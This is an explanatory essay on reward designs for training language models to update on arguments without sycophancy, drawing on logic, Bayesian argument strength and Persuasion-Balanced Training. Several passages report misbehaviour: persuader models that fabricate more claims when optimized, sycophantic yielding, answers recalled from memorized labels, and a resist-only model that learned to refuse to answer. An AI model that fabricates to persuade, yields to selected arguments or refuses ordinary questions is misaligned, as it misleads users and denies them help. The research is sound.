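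Circular arguments weaken the one advantage that soundness has over correctness. A user can turn any true claim into a sound argument by using it as its own premise, and the reward would then favour yielding to what is really a bare assertion. For example, argument (4) becomes sound if the user adds "and the platypus lays eggs" to its premises. Rewards for soundness and correctness would then differ only because of how users phrase their claims.

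A program could reject arguments that repeat the conclusion word for word, but it would miss the committee example. Biro and Harvey Siegel propose that a serious argument needs premises that are more acceptable than its conclusion and that people can know independently of it. A developer can't always tell from the text whether an argument meets this requirement. Even argument (1) is doubtful, because a zoologist couldn't establish that all monotremes lay eggs without checking platypuses. But a child who read the generalization in a textbook could still use it to learn something new about the platypus.

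### Evidence that falls short of proof

Inductive arguments are never sound because they are not valid. Ma and colleagues gave their models reference notes, which make an answer more probable without guaranteeing it, because even a reliable reference work contains mistakes. A model rewarded only for updating on sound arguments would earn nothing for correcting itself after reading such a note. This is a serious drawback because training against sycophancy can already leave models too stubborn. The philosopher Hamblin, who wrote about fallacies, thought it "totally misleading" to treat formal proof as the ideal of rational argument (Johnson, 2011, *The Coherence of Hamblin's Fallacies*).

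Adding the premise "if the note says that the platypus lays eggs, then it does" would make the argument valid. Since the note does say so, this premise is true, on the truth-table reading of "if", exactly when the platypus lays eggs. The repaired argument is then sound exactly when the answer is correct, so rewarding soundness here is the same as rewarding correctness.

Another option is to relax the validity requirement. Allen cites the philosopher Alvin Goldman's definition of a good argument as one that has true premises and is either valid or inductively strong. The reference note would then count as a good argument, but so would argument (3), whose conclusion is false. A good argument would no longer guarantee a true conclusion, and the developer would need a way to measure inductive strength.

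### True, known or accepted premises

In his 1970 book *Fallacies*, Charles Hamblin compared three standards for premises: that they be true, known to be true, or accepted. According to notes on the book from McMaster University, he moved to the second because he thought truth alone was insufficient, and to the third because, in practice, people reason well from premises they accept, even if one turns out to be false.

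As a training target, the first standard is the soundness reward. The second is even stricter, rewarding the model only when the model knows that the premises are true. The model would earn nothing for updating on a user's news about the museum until it had confirmed the news. The second standard doesn't help with the murder trial either, because nobody can know something false. But Hamblin paired it with a requirement that the conclusion be in doubt without the argument, which rules out "C, therefore C".

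The third standard requires only that the person an argument is aimed at accept its premises, as *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) explains. A developer could ask the model which premises it accepts, but asking before the user speaks would mean that new information can never count, while asking afterwards would reward a sycophantic model, which accepts whatever users tell it, for yielding to every valid argument. Harman's objection applies even without sycophancy, since a model that accepts the premises of (2) might do better to give one up.

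Many later writers replaced "accepted" with "acceptable", meaning reasonable for that person to accept. By this standard, White's jury was right to be convinced. Allen doubts that acceptability is always easier to judge than truth, because it depends on everything the person has seen and already believes. A developer using this standard would need to know the same things about the model.

Hamblin, quoted in *Four Critical Essays on Argumentation*, called truth and validity "onlookers' concepts" because they presuppose someone who can see the whole scene. In training, the developer often has this view, which the model never has. Johnson replied to Hamblin that theories that drop the truth requirement still rely on it. For instance, a textbook he co-wrote replaced truth with acceptability but still defined inconsistent premises as ones that can't be true together.

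### Sound claims that mislead

Chan and colleagues argue in an April 2026 position paper that a claim can follow from true premises and still mislead. Suppose a fact-checking system has verified that tariffs for France will go up 10%. It must then accept "Tariffs for either France or some other European countries will go up 10%", because "A or B" follows from "A". But people who hear "A or B" usually take both to be possible, so they will infer that other countries may face higher tariffs, though nothing the system has verified supports that. In another example, the system derives "If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%", and readers infer that a rate cut would prevent the increase.

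Their remedy is to have a language model list what readers would infer from a claim, then score the claim by how many of those inferences the verified facts entail. They report no experiments, and the remedy may penalize honest claims. For example, if the verified statement is that the Fed may raise interest rates by 0.5%, readers will infer that the Fed may not raise them. Chan and colleagues consider this inference reasonable, but the statement doesn't entail it, so even a word-for-word repetition of the statement would lose points.

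They also consider the reply that developers could keep soundness and add a second criterion. If a claim has to meet both, the system rejects reasonable inferences that aren't logically sound, such as the one about the Fed. If meeting either is enough, the misleading tariff claim passes because it is sound. A training reward has the same problem. If the added criterion is that the argument must raise the probability of its conclusion, requiring both would still deny credit for reference notes, and requiring either would still give credit for "C, therefore C".

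The tariff example carries over less well to models. A reader of the fact-checked claim sees only "France or some other European countries", whereas a model given the whole argument also sees the premise about France. It can therefore tell that the other countries are there only because logic allows the speaker to add them. The danger remains when the user leaves out the premise, or when the model accepts the argument and later repeats only its conclusion to someone else.

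Chan and colleagues conclude that training shouldn't enforce formal logic on models that have to predict what people will infer, because it could suppress the models' ability to recognize what speakers imply. This is a prediction about models that screen claims for human readers, but a conversational model needs that ability too, since users imply much of what they mean. A developer could test the prediction by training a model on a soundness reward and then checking whether it still infers that someone who says "It's possible that the museum is open" isn't sure.

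## Rewarding a model for updating by evidential weight

Unlike a reward for soundness, a reward for evidential weight can cover reference notes, surveys and eyewitness reports as well as proofs. The model earns it by changing its confidence as much as the argument warrants, whether a lot, a little or not at all.

### How far an argument should move a probability

Bayes' theorem gives the amount. It is simplest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 10% has odds of 1 to 9. The odds before someone hears an argument are the prior odds, and the odds afterwards are the posterior odds:

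posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model assigns a 10% probability to a rival of its own answer, and a user then argues for the rival. If the model would be three times as likely to meet this argument when the rival is right as when it is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 3. The rival's odds rise from 1/9 to 3/9, and its probability from 10% to 25%. An argument with a likelihood ratio of 27 would instead raise the odds to 27/9 and the probability to 75%.

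After the first argument, the model should keep its answer but say it is less sure than before. Only a ratio above 9 makes the rival more probable than not, and that threshold depends on the model's initial confidence.

| Probability before the argument | After a ratio of 1 | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 96% |

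The platypus arguments fit this scheme. Someone who thinks the platypus is equally likely to lay eggs or bear live young, and then learns that 99% of mammal species bear live young, should become 99% confident that it bears live young, so the statistic has a ratio of 99 for them. For someone who already knows that the platypus is an egg-laying monotreme, the ratio is about 1. The argument from the letter P has a ratio of 1 for almost everyone, since the two names would start with the same letter however platypuses reproduced.

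Even a bare assertion can have some weight. Suppose a question has two possible answers and users who dispute the model's answer are right 60% of the time. A user's disagreement then has a ratio of 60/40, or 1.5, and should raise the model's confidence in the user's answer from 10% to about 14%. Repeating the disagreement adds almost nothing, because users usually repeat what they believe whether or not it is true. On this account, a sycophantic model updates as though the ratio were 20 instead of 1.5.

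### Scoring the change

To reward the right amount of change, a developer needs the model's probability as well as its answer. The model can state the probability, or the developer can ask the question many times and count the answers. The simplest score is the squared distance from the correct posterior, with smaller distances earning higher rewards. If the correct posterior is 25%, a model that stays at 10% is off by 0.15 and loses 0.0225, while one that jumps to 75% loses 0.25. If the correct posterior is 75%, the model that stays at 10% loses 0.4225, so the same formula penalizes both stubbornness and sycophancy.

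The correct posterior depends on the prior, however, and the developer has to choose whose prior to use. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) distinguishes how convinced an argument leaves someone from how much it changes their mind. Scoring the model's final probability against a reference figure grades both its background knowledge and its response to the argument. To grade only the response, the developer can multiply the model's own prior odds by the likelihood ratio and score its final odds against the result.

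If the developer grades only how a model updates, a model that starts out certain of its answer can ignore every argument and still get a perfect score, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Hahn and Oaksford treat this mathematical property as a virtue in a theory of argument, since an argument can work only on someone who is at least somewhat open to change. In training, the developer would also have to score the starting probabilities, which requires knowing how often similar answers are right.

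Sometimes nothing determines which prior is correct. Hahn and Oaksford discuss an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, in which half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. Someone who considers "white" and "coloured" equally likely gives white a probability of 1/2, but someone who considers "white", "red" and "blue" equally likely gives it 1/3. After an argument for white with a likelihood ratio of 3, they should be at 75% and 60%. Both answers are reasonable, and the two people can still agree on the ratio, so the ratio is the better thing to ask human labelers for.

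Some scholars of argument, including Douglas Walton, object that people usually can't assign probabilities to their premises. Hahn and Oaksford reply that the probabilities can be as coarse as the occasion allows, such as a five-point scale from 0.1 ("very unlikely") to 0.9 ("almost certain"). Training labels this coarse could still distinguish an argument that should change a model's belief slightly from one that should reverse it.

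Users also tend to offer several reasons at once. Sevilla (2021), in *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks*, calls arguments independent when their combined effect equals the product of their separate effects. Two independent newspaper reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, should move a model from 10% to 50%. If the second newspaper copied the first, the model should move only to 25%, and a labeler who rated each report separately would set the target too high.

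### Weight as the amount of evidence

The economist John Maynard Keynes used "weight" in another sense in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), to mean the amount of relevant evidence someone has, whichever way it points. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses and another has seen 500 heads in 1,000. Both may put the chance of heads on the next toss at 50%, but the second has far more evidence. If both began by treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely, and the next toss lands heads, the first should move to 60% and the second to 50.05%.

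A score for a single update doesn't measure how much evidence a model's credence rests on. Two models may both give a claim 50%, one because it is guessing and the other because it has weighed a great deal of balanced evidence. The developer could tell them apart by offering each a further argument and seeing how far its credence moves.

Pfeifer and Pankka (2017), in *Modeling the Ellsberg Paradox by Argument Strength*, include precision in their measure of argument strength. The measure finds the lowest and highest probabilities for the conclusion that the premises allow, then multiplies the midpoint by one minus the gap. They apply it to an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3, so the argument for betting on red scores 0.33. The probability of drawing black could be anything from 0 to 2/3, which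 has the same midpoint, but the argument for betting on black scores only 0.11. Of 60 students, 73% ranked the argument for red as stronger, which fits the measure. The measure shows how firmly the premises fix a probability but not how far a hearer's probability should move, so it can't replace the likelihood ratio as a target for updating.

### Fallacies as weak arguments

Logic textbooks list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy, a form of argument that looks good but isn't. An example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." Yet people accept "This drug is safe, because nobody has found any side effects", which also argues from a lack of evidence. The difference depends on the content of the arguments, so logic can't explain it. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) conclude that the textbook examples are "not unsound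 but simply weak".

The drug case shows how the strength of evidence varies. Suppose a test detects 80% of toxic drugs and clears 95% of safe ones, and a drug is as likely as not to be toxic. A clear result comes up for 95% of safe drugs and 20% of toxic ones, a ratio of 4.75, which raises the probability that the drug is safe from 50% to 83%. A bad result comes up for 80% of toxic drugs and 5% of safe ones, a ratio of 16, which raises the probability that it is toxic from 50% to 94%. With this test, finding toxicity is stronger evidence than failing to find it, but failing to find it still counts. If the test detected only 5% of toxic drugs, and cleared safe ones as before, a clear result would have a ratio of 1 and no weight.

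Unlike the drug argument, the ghost argument uses the absence of a denial to support something's existence. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, show that this form can be strong too. Someone asks the organizer of a staff picnic whether Smith is coming, and the organizer answers, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming". If nobody has replied yet, this isn't evidence either way. If everybody has replied, Smith is coming. Suppose 90% of staff have replied, and people who aren't coming reply as quickly as everyone else. If Smith is coming, he certainly hasn't declined, and if he isn't, there is a 10% chance that he hasn't declined yet. The likelihood ratio is 10, so someone who thought Smith was 50% likely to come should now be 91% sure. The ghost argument is like the picnic before any replies come in, because nobody would expect to have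 a proof that ghosts don't exist even if there were none.

Hahn and colleagues tested whether people judge arguments this way. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated how convinced a character should be, from 0 to 10. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58, against 3.21 for unreliable ones such as street interviews. The character's initial belief made a much smaller difference, with ratings averaging 4.47 when the character began "fairly convinced" of the claim and 4.32 when the character only "sort of believed" it. In a second experiment, with 72 undergraduates, arguments with the same form as the ghost argument averaged 3.36. On one topic, whether a book was on a library's shelves, participants found this form more convincing than the ordinary argument from a lack of evidence. The ratings move in the directions Bayes' theorem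 predicts, but they don't show that people move by the right amounts.

The same approach explains why "the platypus lays eggs, therefore the platypus lays eggs" is a poor argument despite being sound. It doesn't change conviction, so Hahn and Oaksford rank arguments that restate their premises as the weakest possible. The approach also gives no weight to irrelevant premises, which logic allows in valid arguments. Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, point out that "A, therefore B or not B" is valid even when A has nothing to do with B. A has no weight here because the conclusion was already certain.

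Judging an argument about what to do takes more than a likelihood ratio. Hahn and Oaksford's example is the slippery slope argument, such as the claim that banning automatic weapons would be a first step towards a communist state. The strength of such an argument depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. They note that "legalizing cannabis will lead to more heroin use" is a stronger objection than "legalizing cannabis will lead to more people listening to reggae", even if both outcomes are equally probable. A developer who rewards models for updating by evidential weight is therefore training the models' beliefs, and has to decide separately how those beliefs should affect their actions.

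### Good evidence for a wrong answer

Argument (3), the statistic about mammals, gives some hearers strong support for a false conclusion. A correctness reward would penalize a model for believing that conclusion. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that developers should instead judge an update "ex ante", by the support available when the model answers. The model doesn't know the right answer at that point. Credible evidence can favour a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true, so judging by the outcome would hold the model responsible for information it couldn't have used.

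Their argument is part of their wider claim that sycophancy is ordinary updating that gives the user's assertion too much weight. It fits their finding that four frontier models updated more on claims from apparently credible sources than on claims from the user.

The ex ante standard gives sensible results in the cases where soundness did not. White's jury was right to convict him, although the evidence later proved false. Two users who each report that the museum is shut give a model equally strong evidence, so it should respond to both in the same way even if one is mistaken.

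Rewarding a model for updating by evidential weight need not be too lenient toward fake citations, even though they look just like real ones. The model's evidence includes what it knows about the people who cite such papers. Take the fake white paper that made a model change its date for America's first train. Suppose that 30% of users who dispute a date and are right mention a paper like this, and that 10% of those who are wrong invent one. The likelihood ratio is 3, so a model that was 95% sure of its date should still be about 86% sure, and it can see that switching would be a mistake without finding out whether the paper exists.

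The drawback is that the developer must estimate the ratio instead of looking up an answer. Outcomes can still help check the estimates in bulk. Across many cases where the labels give the rival answer a 75% probability, the rival should be right about three times in four. If it is right only half the time, the labels assign too much weight to the arguments, although no single outcome could have revealed this.

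### Arguments that add no new facts

Rewarding evidential weight works poorly for proofs, which the validity check handles best. Proofs report no new facts about the world. An ideal Bayesian, a reasoner whose probabilities obey every rule of probability theory, already gives each mathematical truth a probability of 1 and believes every logical consequence of its other beliefs. Hahn and Oaksford accept this requirement, holding that rational agents should be committed to the consequences of their beliefs whether or not they have ever thought of them. No proof could change an ideal Bayesian's mind, so if developers rewarded models for matching its updates, they would train them to learn nothing from mathematical arguments.

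No real reasoner has unlimited time to compute. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage observed that someone betting on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. The same year, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a realistic theory should let people learn from deduction as they learn from observation. On this approach, a probability reflects both the information someone has and how far they have worked out what follows from it, so a proof can count as evidence.

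Suppose a user asks whether 8,633 is prime. The model quickly answers that it is, but gives a 20% probability that it has smaller factors. The user writes, "It's 89 times 97," and the model multiplies the two numbers and gets 8,633. Assume that its multiplication confirms correct factors 99% of the time and wrongly confirms incorrect ones 1% of the time, and that a user who offers factors always has the right ones if there are any. If 8,633 were prime, any factors the user offered would be wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 99. The odds that the number has smaller factors rise from 1/4 to 99/4, which is a probability of 96%. Nearly all of the weight comes from the model's own check. If it had taken the user's word without multiplying, the ratio would depend on how often users get such things right.

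The weight of an argument then depends on how much thinking the hearer has done as well as on what the hearer knows. A model that had already found the factors would gain nothing from the message. Labels made for a model that answers at once would therefore be wrong for the same model with an hour to reason. A bare challenge such as "Are you sure?" may have a ratio close to 1, but it can prompt a model with room to reason to correct itself. A score that considered only the user's message would penalize that correction. The developer could avoid this by letting the model reason at length both before and after the challenge, so that the challenge isn't its first opportunity to think.

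The reply has a drawback, because the theory is much less exact for reasoners who can't compute everything. Probability theory doesn't determine how confident a model should be that 8,633 is prime after two seconds of thought. The developer can only measure how often the model is right after two seconds on many questions of the same kind.

### Arguments that a persuader has selected

Users who want to change a model's mind choose what to show it. Suppose someone can make a convincing case for 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. A convincing case then has a likelihood ratio of 90/10, or 9, and should raise a model's confidence in a claim from 10% to 50%, provided the persuader made one attempt and would have shown the model the result either way. If the persuader instead makes twenty independent attempts and shows only a convincing one, at least one attempt is almost certain to succeed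 for a true claim. For a false claim, the chance that all twenty fail is 0.9^20, or about 12%, so at least one succeeds 88% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1/0.88, or about 1.14.

| Attempts | Convincing case if the claim is true | Convincing case if it is false | Likelihood ratio | A claim at 10% should rise to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% |
| 2 | 99% | 19% | 5.2 | 37% |
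| 5 | Over 99.9% | 41% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 65% | 1.5 | 15% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 88% | 1.14 | 11% |

The text of the argument can be identical in every row, so the model would need information about how the persuader produced it, which it usually lacks. A user can ask another language model for twenty drafts, or start a new conversation after each failure, and many assistants keep no record of earlier attempts. Suppose half of all persuaders make one attempt and half make twenty. Together they find a convincing case for 95% of true claims and 49% of false ones, a ratio of 1.9. This is much closer to the persistent group's ratio than to the single-attempt group's, because persistent persuaders produce most of the convincing cases for false claims.

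The collapse depends on the attempts being independent. If every draft arguing for a false claim shares the same fatal weakness, writing more drafts won't help much. In the extreme case, a convincing argument exists for 10% of false claims and for none of the rest, so the ratio stays near 10 after any number of attempts. Arguments that a model can check come close to this extreme. A persuader could write a thousand messages claiming that a prime number is composite, and none of them would contain a correct factorization into smaller numbers. Selection does the most damage when an argument counts as convincing only because the model can't see what is wrong with it.

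The ratio can also fall below 1, in which case an argument counts against its own conclusion. Suppose 5% of genuine password requests and 50% of fraudulent ones come with a long explanation of why the usual checks don't apply. The explanation has a ratio of 0.1, so a reader should trust the request less after reading it.

These calculations imply that the source of the training arguments matters as much as their text. If labelers each write one honest argument for every claim, a model can learn to respond as though every ratio were 9. Users who search for an argument that works can then easily mislead it. If the training arguments all come from persistent attackers, the model will learn to discount good arguments from sincere users, which can lead to overcorrection.

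### Epistemic learned helplessness

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, recommends a simpler defence in *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a 2013 essay that he reposted on his blog Slate Star Codex in 2019. When a friend complained that many people lack the skill of accepting the conclusion of a valid argument, Alexander decided that teaching them this skill would be "a terrible idea". As a young man he had read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes, and found him obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after reading other fringe historians, who were about as convincing as Velikovsky and contradicted one another. Since most of them had to be wrong, he concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and decided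 to accept what professors of archaeology believe.

Alexander defends this as correct Bayesian reasoning. If a false argument sounds just as convincing to him as a true one, the ratio described above is 1, so how convincing an argument sounds is no evidence either way and he should keep his prior. He thinks that for most people, most of the time, acting on clever arguments is a mistake, because anyone who argues better than they do could talk them into anything.

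His conclusion goes further than the calculation supports. He says he would refuse to "admit even the slightest possibility" that the unorthodox historian is right, but that follows only if false arguments are exactly as convincing as true ones. A ratio of 1.14 would still justify a small change. That change hardly matters for one argument, but the ratios of twenty such independent arguments would multiply to about 14, enough to raise a claim's probability from 10% to 60%.

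The policy protects false beliefs as well as true ones. Alexander points out that in some circles "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird, so a person there who refused all weird conclusions would go on believing in astrology. Deferring to experts helps only when the experts are right. A law student commenting on the essay brought up *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 case in which the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization. The student found that nearly everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments, and that only one justice, Pierce Butler, dissented. The case supports Alexander, since the arguments that convinced the other justices were bad. But a layperson who deferred to prestigious opinion would have sided with the majority.

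Alexander accepts much of this. He trusts his own reasoning in most matters and reserves helplessness for "infamously deceptive arguments" in fields he knows little about. He also thinks only people who never develop the habit can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. His position is therefore close to using a low ratio where the hearer can't check the argument and persuaders are well practiced, and a higher one elsewhere. The remaining disagreement is whether people, or models, can confine the habit to those fields. Someone who learns that refusing to listen is safe may stop listening in fields where they could have judged the argument.

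A model is better equipped than Alexander's average person to judge arguments, but it is also easier to target. It has read the professors of archaeology as well as the fringe historians, so its prior on ancient history is better than most people's, and it can check many arguments that a layperson can't. However, persuaders can test arguments on it thousands of times, and an argument that works in one conversation will probably work in others with the same model.

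### What developers ask of a model that meets a compelling argument

*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's statement of the character and behaviour it wants from its model Claude, sets different standards for what Claude believes and what it does. The standard for belief is close to evidential weight. Claude should have "calibrated uncertainty in claims based on evidence and sound reasoning", even where this puts it at odds with official scientific or government bodies. It should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and it should disagree with experts when it has good reason to. When Claude tries to persuade people, it may share evidence and give well-reasoned arguments but may not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses.

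Anthropic wants some of Claude's conduct to stay the same whatever arguments it hears. It wants Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight of AI, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning, and wants this disposition to withstand "attempts by people to convince Claude that harmful behavior is justified". It also wants Claude to observe a short list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack, even if someone has convinced it that ethics requires otherwise.

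Anthropic generally prefers judgement to fixed rules, but it favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe, where individual judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. These reasons fit the fact that an argument is weaker evidence when someone has selected it for being persuasive. An attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually find an argument that Claude can't fault, but this gains the attacker nothing if Claude's conduct never depends on such arguments.

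OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The research note *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) quotes the February 2025 edition as allowing the model to "politely push back" when a request conflicts with established principles or the user's best interests. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the same edition was meant to make models act as a "firm sounding board" for users' ideas. Both passages concern models agreeing too readily.

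OpenAI governs its models' conduct with a chain of command, which ranks its own instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people might disagree with the result in a particular case. An argument that breaking a rule would be good for the world therefore gives the model no authority to break it. But a user can change many default behaviours just by asking, without giving an argument, because OpenAI lets users and developers override most of its guidelines.

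Both companies describe aims that their models may not meet. Anthropic says that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution. OpenAI has published tests of how well its models follow the Model Spec, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls a "north star".

Evidential weight is a safer training target when belief is kept separate from conduct. A model could earn the full reward for raising its probability that a safety rule is mistaken from 10% to 75%, report the change honestly, and still follow the rule. But rewarding a model for being persuaded by good arguments about facts might also make it more likely to break rules when given good arguments for breaking them. A developer would therefore have to test the model's conduct as well as its probabilities.

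## Rewarding the correct answer and leaving the argument unjudged

To reward correctness, a developer lets a user argue with the model, asks the model for its final answer, and gives 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This requires only an answer key, whereas rewarding evidential weight requires someone to estimate how much weight each argument deserves.

*Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, attributes the popularity of rewards based only on the final answer partly to their simplicity. A final answer usually has to meet a clear standard, whereas judgements of intermediate steps are subjective and inconsistent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says these rewards need few resources and scale well wherever an automatic checker exists, but don't show which step led to success or failure.

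A correctness reward can teach a model to respond to arguments only if arguments tend to favour the truth. Some evidence suggests that they do. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate between AI systems than after advice from a single system. In the formal model of *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025), debaters who accept only valid arguments move steadily towards the truth. If they sometimes accept invalid ones, further arguments can move them away from it.

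### Accuracy over many cases

Suppose a model has to choose a final answer after hearing an argument. Its expected reward for choosing an answer y is

expected reward = P(y is right | the question, the argument and everything else the model knows)

The model therefore earns the most, on average, by choosing whichever answer the total evidence makes most probable.

For example, suppose that in 1,000 cases a model is 70% sure of its own answer and gives a rival answer the other 30%. If it is well calibrated, the rival is right in 300 cases and wrong in 700. If users offer a certain kind of argument for 60% of the right rivals and 20% of the wrong ones, the model meets the argument in 180 cases where the rival is right and 140 where it is wrong. Switching earns 180 points in those 320 cases and staying earns 140, so training favours switching without the developer having to rate the argument.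 This agrees with Bayes' theorem, since a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the rival's probability from 30% to 56%.

This reward is coarser than a reward for evidential weight, because a model that is 51% sure of an answer earns the same for giving it as one that is 99% sure. The developer can fix this by asking the model for a probability p and penalizing it by (1 − p)² if the claim is true and p² if it is false. If the correct posterior is q, the average penalty is

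(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is the squared distance from the correct posterior, which is the score described earlier for rewarding evidential weight. The model can't change the second term, so it does best by stating q. In this form, a correctness reward is a noisy version of the evidential target, and the noise averages out over many cases.

The derivation assumes that misleading arguments appear as often in training as in the world. It also doesn't cover how the model arrives at the most probable answer.

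### Recalling the answer

If the model already knows the answers to the training questions, it can earn full marks without reading the arguments. Ignoring them is reasonable on those questions, but the model doesn't learn what to do when it doesn't know the answer, and it may learn to trust its memory in general.

*ConvMem* (2026) describes a possible case of this in an agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent had to name a filmmaker from a document that called him "Lev Yilmaz". It answered "Levni Yilmaz", which matched the dataset's answer key but not the document. *ConvMem* concludes that the agent had memorized the label. The agent may instead have known the longer name from other text, but either way the answer came from memory.

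Models don't usually rely so completely on memory instead of reading. *MemoReason* (2026) tested models on documents in which fictitious details replaced the real ones. The models did worse, but few of their wrong answers were the real-world answers they would have given from memory alone.

### Who writes the arguments

In the example above, the argument was worth following because users offered it more often for right answers. If the developer instead has a language model write an equally convincing argument for the rival in all 1,000 cases, staying earns 700 points and switching earns 300, so the model being trained learns to ignore the argument. If the developer includes only cases where the rival is right, it learns to switch every time.

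Developers often use language models to write training arguments, and arguing for the truth may give models less of an advantage than it gives people. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims than for false ones, but language models did not. This may be because the models were more persuasive overall, or because people find deliberate deception difficult.

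Training a persuader can also make its arguments less reliable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, a persuader went from fabricating about one claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Training a model on such arguments, like training it on arguments from persistent attackers, could make it too sceptical of honest users.

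Simulated users can distort even simple objections. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real chatbot conversations in which the assistant disputed something the user said, and compared the user's reply with one written by a language model playing the user. A judge model rated whether the assistant was right.

| Who replied | Pushed back when the assistant was right | Pushed back when it was wrong | Likelihood ratio for the assistant being wrong |
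|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 19.3% | 23.8% | 1.2 |
| Simulated users | 21.1% | 48.8% | 2.3 |

An assistant that was 80% sure of its position should still be about 76% sure after a real user pushes back, but only 63% sure after the simulated user does. Training with this simulator would therefore make a model give way too readily to real users. The evidence for this is tentative, because when a different model judged correctness in about 150 of the conversations, the ratios for real and simulated users were both about 1.9. Huang also found that some other simulators behaved more like real users, at least in how they reacted to being contradicted.

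### Luck in single cases

In the example with 320 arguments, switching is the right policy, but it gets no reward in 140 cases, just as a model gets no reward for believing argument (3), the statistic about mammals. These errors cancel out if the model meets many new cases that look alike, but they may not if training repeats a small set of questions, because the model can memorize the right answer to each one.

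In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model had to compare the forces between two pairs of magnets. Matching poles repel, but the model treated a pair with matching poles facing each other as attracting, and still chose the right option. A reward based only on the answer would reinforce the mistake.

How often a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning depends on the task. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that this was very rare on maths problems, which it attributes to the large number of possible answers. When models judged which of two replies was better, they often chose correctly but gave a flawed critique. A model deciding whether to keep its own answer or take the user's also has only two main options, so it may often be right for a bad reason.

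### Persuasion-Balanced Training

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, October 2024) was an early attempt to use an answer key to train models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. In its method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), two small models discuss a trivia question. They first answer separately, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns as persuader and listener. The persuader tries logic, emotion or claims of expertise, and the listener is told either to resist or to accept. Each instruction produces a different reply, so the conversation branches into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

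Each reply in the tree gets a score:

score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right (otherwise 0) + the scores of all the replies that directly follow it

A reply that rejects a wrong answer can therefore score well by leading to right answers later, even if it only says "I disagree". The researchers compared alternative replies at the same point in the conversation and marked the higher-scoring one as better. However, the formula can favor the worse reply. Accepting a right answer ends the branch with a score of 1, but keeping a wrong one could score more if the other model then restates the right answer in several replies.

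Most of the pairs rewarded resistance, so the researchers discarded some of those to balance them with pairs that rewarded acceptance. They trained three models on the preferred replies, then on the pairs with DPO. For comparison, they also trained versions only to resist or only to accept.

In one test, the model answered a trivia question and was then told, "I don't think so. Are you sure?" This challenge lowered Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy from 73.1% to 40.1%. After PBT, the model's accuracy was 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it. The version trained only to resist lost 0.4 points, but it started at 43.9%, partly because in some training runs the model learned to refuse to answer.

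Another test was split evenly between attempts to talk a model out of a right answer and out of a wrong one. Averaged over the three models, accuracy rose from 48.87% before training to 63.88% after PBT. Nearly all the gain came from the models keeping right answers more often, 65% of the time instead of 36%, while their rate of accepting corrections stayed at about 62%. Holding that rate steady is still an achievement, since training Llama-3.1-70B only to resist persuasion cut its acceptance of corrections from 61.5% to 13.7%.

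Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how a PBT-trained Llama-3.1-8B decided whether to switch answers. They fitted a statistical model to predict its decisions from six features, including the probability Llama gave to each answer, how confident each speaker sounded, and whether the proposed answer was right. The predictions were 96.4% accurate, but only the two answer probabilities were significant, and using those two alone gave 95.9% accuracy. The trained Llama switched when it gave the other answer a higher probability than its own.

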